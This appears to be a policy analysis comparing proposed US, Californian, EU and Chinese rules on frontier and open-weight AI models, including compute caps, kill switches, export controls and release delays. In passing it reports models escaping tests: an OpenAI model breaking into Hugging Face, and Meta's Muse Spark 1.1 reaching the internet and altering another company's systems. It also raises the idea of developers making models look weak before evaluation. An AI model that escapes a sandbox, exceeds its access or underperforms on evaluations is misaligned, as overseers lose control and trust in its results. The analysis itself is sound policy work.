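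| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What release requires | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Government approval | Meeting government safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator may require them |

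The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could delay the public's access to a new model, but the laboratory could meanwhile use the model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, so it would cover systems like the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. It is also the only one of the three proposals that deals directly with extremely rapid development. It would let CAISI, the government's testing body, make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

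A limit on American companies alone would slow them but not their foreign competitors. Suppose CAISI allowed the length of tasks that closed models can finish to double only once a year, instead of every 5.5 months. If open models kept to the trend Mozilla found, they would catch up in less than five months, compared with about 11 months without the limit. Their progress would probably slow as their developers ran out of better models to imitate. Still, open models would trail closed ones by less time, and the limit would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek from going further.

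The bills' effect on open-weight models would depend largely on what they count as deployment and which developers they cover. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defined deployment to include releasing an open-source system. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 applied its full licensing scheme only to companies with very high revenue and AI spending. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an early analysis which found that this bill would not end open releases, but that the regulator could later change the thresholds.

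Revenue thresholds favor developers that give their models away. A threshold of, say, $500 million a year would cover Anthropic and exempt DeepSeek, even if their models were equally dangerous.

Supporters of open models objected to the July bill anyway, because a future government might use it against them. Mowshowitz replied that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any model under any circumstances. This seems right, since approval before release is the last chance to stop an open-weight model. If a regulator wrongly approves a closed model, it can later order the developer to withdraw it. A standard of proof that is reasonable for closed models may therefore be too low for open ones.

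The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to start. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At the recent pace, the tasks that closed models can finish would grow almost tenfold in that time. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will also have to introduce their bills again.

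### A cap on research computing in California

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would affect speed sooner. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in December 2026, and its two main rules would apply from April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the bill could "meaningfully slow down AI development" (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). They work with the AI Futures Project, which has advised one of the bill's sponsoring organizations.

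Under the first rule, a very large developer may use only a limited share of its computing power for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It can use the rest to serve customers, so the limit would slow frontier development without reducing access to existing models. The limit might widen access, because a developer with spare chips has a reason to lower its prices.

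If a cap limited research to 30% of a laboratory's computing power, a laboratory that used 70 units for customers could use 30 for research. If open models then took half its customers, it would need 35 units to serve the rest and could use only 15 for research, unless idle chips counted toward the total. Strong open models would then directly slow a closed laboratory, even if its investors were willing to pay for more research. But a laboratory that doubled its total computing power could also double its research. The cap would reduce the amount of research at any given time, but the frontier could still speed up as companies built more data centers.

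The second rule requires a delay before a developer uses a new model for its own research. For a set period after the model's weights last changed, the developer could train it, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but not to automate frontier research. Consider a laboratory whose next model needs 12 months of work at the old pace, and whose newest model makes that work four times as fast. Without the rule, the work takes three months. With a two-month wait, the laboratory does two months of work at the old pace and the remaining ten in two and a half, for a total of four and a half months. (The saving in speed is smaller if an older model can help during the wait.)

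This addresses a central part of an intelligence explosion, which most release rules miss because they regulate what happens outside the company. But the bill covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model. Smaller developers could download a new open-weight model and use it for research immediately. Congress might also stop the state from enforcing the law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years.

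### Why an off switch fails for published weights

In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in response to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and others. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers, on request or in a crisis. The idea has support in both parties. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

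A company can shut down a closed model because every copy runs on computers that it or its licensees control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, as with Kimi K3, it cannot shut down the copies other people run, even if ordered to. The developer could supply software that requires permission before each run, but users could replace it with their own. It could also train the model to stop on a signal, but users could train the model to ignore that signal.

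Hosting companies could turn off their own copies, and a government could order those within its reach to do so. That would cut off most ordinary customers but would not affect a foreign host or a criminal group with a private copy.

A law that required an off switch for every model would therefore ban near-frontier open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids this by covering only models that companies host. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, points out that open models are exempt because they can't be switched off, which is also what makes them unsafe.

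Mowshowitz finds weaknesses in the bill's treatment of closed models too. The largest fine is about $20 million a day, while Anthropic was earning roughly $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a court order would matter more than the fine. Coverage also depends on the revenue a model has already earned, so a new model would start out exempt, and one that a company never sold might stay exempt. The bill would not slow frontier development in ordinary times, but it would make an emergency pause easier for the companies it covers.

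### A safety review without open models

The US government reviews new frontier models before release under an officially voluntary program. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the program apparently leaves out open-weight models, partly because Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies campaigned for them.

During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would then need no review because open-weight models are excluded. MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it any less likely to behave this way.

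Excluding open models from review also changes the competition between open and closed developers. If a laboratory normally has a four-month lead over open models, a one-month review of closed models alone takes away a quarter of it. By Dean Ball's reasoning, the lost sales would discourage investment and slow the frontier slightly. But this would be a poor way to slow it, because the burden falls on closed models, which can still be withdrawn after release.

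A common objection is that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around closed models' safeguards by distilling the models or training them further. This reply is weak because a closed developer can watch for such attempts and stop them. A better reply is that reviewers can retrain the open model for harmful purposes themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge it by what it can do without safeguards.

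MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail. Such a ban could be enforced against most users, despite claims that it would be unenforceable, because they get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from American cloud companies, and US law covers both. The ban would push a dangerous model out of ordinary business use. MacCarthy concedes that it would not affect users and data centers abroad, and proposes to deal with them through cooperation with China. This is a large gap, because a government would most want to stop well-organized foreign attackers.

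### American measures against Chinese models

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Congress learned of security concerns about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The government later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

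The chairmen argue that an AI model would be harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also think China is using open weights to make other countries dependent. They cite state support for loss-making developers and new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The report has 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, these include:

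- an American open-weight AI initiative
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models

The committees also want to share more information about threats and penalize improper distillation. They believe this distillation accounts for much of China's progress, though others dispute how much.

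Most of these measures would have little effect on how fast frontier AI advances. An inventory of models would help a power company find one with a hidden flaw, and a bar on federal contractors would protect some sensitive systems, but neither would remove a copy from an attacker's computer. The chairmen themselves describe this problem. Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A rule about which models an American bank may use would not stop a similar attack on that bank.

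The Trump administration was considering a milder plan, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said that its AI activity runs mostly on American models and that it runs Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Customers would learn from the notice where a model was developed, but not whether it was safe or whether any data had left the country.

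Officials had not yet restricted Chinese models or punished their developers, although in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation. Software companies were trying to prevent such measures. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). This is a good argument about diffusion, but it doesn't address how cheap near-frontier models affect the next frontier model or attackers.

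### Where export controls can still work

A government can use export controls to cut off access to a closed model quickly, as the United States did in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

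No such order could have recalled an open-weight model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". There are three plausible places to apply them:

- *Before publication.* A government can forbid a developer under its jurisdiction to publish. For the US, this covers Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Moonshot or Zhipu.
- *At the hosts.* American cloud companies own a great many of the chips that large models need. The government could forbid these companies to run a particular model, or require them to identify the customers who use it.
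- *At the chips.* Developers need far more chips to train a near-frontier model than to run it, so chip controls could delay the next Chinese open model even though they can't recall the last one.

Chip controls, if they work, are the most direct way current policies increase how far open models lag behind the frontier. Enforcement was evidently a problem, since Congress was questioning Nvidia's chief executive in December over reports that Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. The controls don't slow frontier development in America and may speed it up, because they leave more chips for American laboratories and delay competition from strong free models.

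### China and the European Union

China's official policy favors openness. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in AI, and the chairmen of the House committees note that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". This policy spreads near-frontier capability around the world and puts pressure on the prices American laboratories charge.

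China's openness with its AI models may not last. According to the chairmen, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Openness suits countries and companies that are behind, but Chinese officials may like it less once an open model could help a foreign government break into Chinese networks. If they restricted access, the open models available to everyone else would fall further behind the best closed ones within months, for reasons unrelated to American law.

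The European Union's AI Act treats open models somewhat more leniently than closed ones. It exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source license from writing some of the technical documentation, as long as they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines deny the exemption to models whose licenses require some users to buy separate commercial rights, so Kimi K3 would probably not qualify.

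The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others based on their capabilities. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Developers of near-frontier open models are therefore likely to have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones, unlike under the American review program.

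The Commission can fine a developer and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But like the kill switch, such an order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Act also has no rule about the pace of development. It may delay a European launch while a developer finishes its safety work, but the developer can keep training.

### Subsidies and restrictions work against each other

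Mowshowitz observes that American officials who worry about Chinese models can offer companies a better American alternative, restrict the Chinese models, or do both. Support for offering an American alternative was growing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly met laboratories to discuss helping American open models catch up with China's. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House committees had also asked whether American companies had to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

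Banning Chinese open models would raise the closed laboratories' revenue, while subsidizing American open models would lower it. In the earlier example based on Jessica Taylor's model, a laboratory earned $240 million a year from its current model when the best open model was worth $14 a month to each customer, and $720 million when the best open model was worth $10. If the $14 model is Chinese and the $10 one is American, an effective ban on Chinese models would triple the laboratory's revenue. That money could pay for the next frontier model. If the government then subsidized an American open model worth $14, the laboratory's revenue would fall back to $240 million.

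So a government that did both successfully would leave the closed laboratories in about the same position as before. American businesses would depend less on China, which is what the committees mainly want. But attackers could then download either of two strong families of open models.

A subsidized American model adds little to the danger if it only matches a Chinese model already on the internet, because criminals can already use that one. If it is more capable, it shortens the lag between closed and open models, and China's developers may respond by publishing something better. If the two governments competed to supply the world's best free model, they would spread capability faster than either would choose to alone.

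People who want frontier development to slow down might still welcome the subsidy, because it takes revenue from closed laboratories and doesn't depend on China's goodwill. But the slowdown is uncertain and would probably be modest, and the subsidy would certainly increase access. They have even less reason to support the ban on Chinese models, since it protects the profits that fund frontier development and doesn't reduce access for attackers abroad.

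### A required delay before open release

A more precise rule would let developers publish weights only after a closed model of similar ability had been available for perhaps six months. Defenders could use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers could download an equivalent.

Sebastian Raschka's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones let us work out what a six-month rule would have done in 2026. The closed model's date in the table is the day a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's general ability.

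| Open model | Matching closed model | Actual release | Earliest release under the rule | Added wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23 April | 27 July | 23 October | 88 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 September | 4 November | 1 March 2027 | 117 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 9 June | 1 December | 9 December | 8 days |

The rule would have held back Moonshot's models for three or four months and Amazon's for about a week. Businesses could have kept using the older open models in the meantime, so they would have lost fairly little. The benefit would depend on whether defenders got the closed model and used the time. Biological defenses take much longer than software repairs, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need a much longer delay or a permanent ban on publication.

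The rule would probably speed up frontier development, though. In the earlier example, a closed laboratory rejected a $600 million training run because an open model due after month 4 cut the gain from upgrading to $560 million. If the law delayed that model until month 8, the gain would be $640 million and the laboratory would go ahead. A guaranteed period without competition from a free model works much like a short patent. A government that wanted both less speed and less access would have to combine the delay with a direct limit on development, such as the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth or California's cap.

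Closed laboratories would also control when the six months began if the period started only when a closed model went on sale. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself could then prevent anyone from publishing an equal one. A regulator could avoid this by starting the period when it learned of a capability in an internal model, or when selected defenders first received access, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

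Measuring ability would be harder than counting days. K3 was about three months behind on general tests but further behind at hacking, so the regulator would need a separate comparison for each dangerous field. Developers would also have a reason to make their models look weak in those fields before release. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, earlier proposed similar monitoring, in which the government would track the difference between open and closed models, compare the evidence with set thresholds and act only when the risks became significant. The House committees' chairmen now say that nobody can assume a safe six-month gap in cybersecurity.

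The US could enforce a delay on its own developers through any of the regulators proposed in Congress. But those developers' open models are already about six months behind, as Ergo shows, so the rule would barely affect them. It would matter most for Chinese models, which the US could delay only by acting on hosts and download sites. American companies would wait for K3.1 Pro while people elsewhere downloaded it from a Chinese site, and a single copy would be enough to supply everyone else.

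Only China's government could make Moonshot and Zhipu wait. It may have reason to, since Chinese hospitals and banks run vulnerable software too. Both developers have also shown some willingness to hold back. Zhipu staged its release of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot limited K3.1 Pro's training. MacCarthy suggests that the US could gain leverage by making access to its market conditional on safety rules for all models, open and closed, foreign and domestic. An agreement on a delay would be much easier to verify than Plan A, because each country would know at once if the other's developers had published too early. But the delay would protect American laboratories' revenue, so Beijing would probably want something in return, such as more chips.
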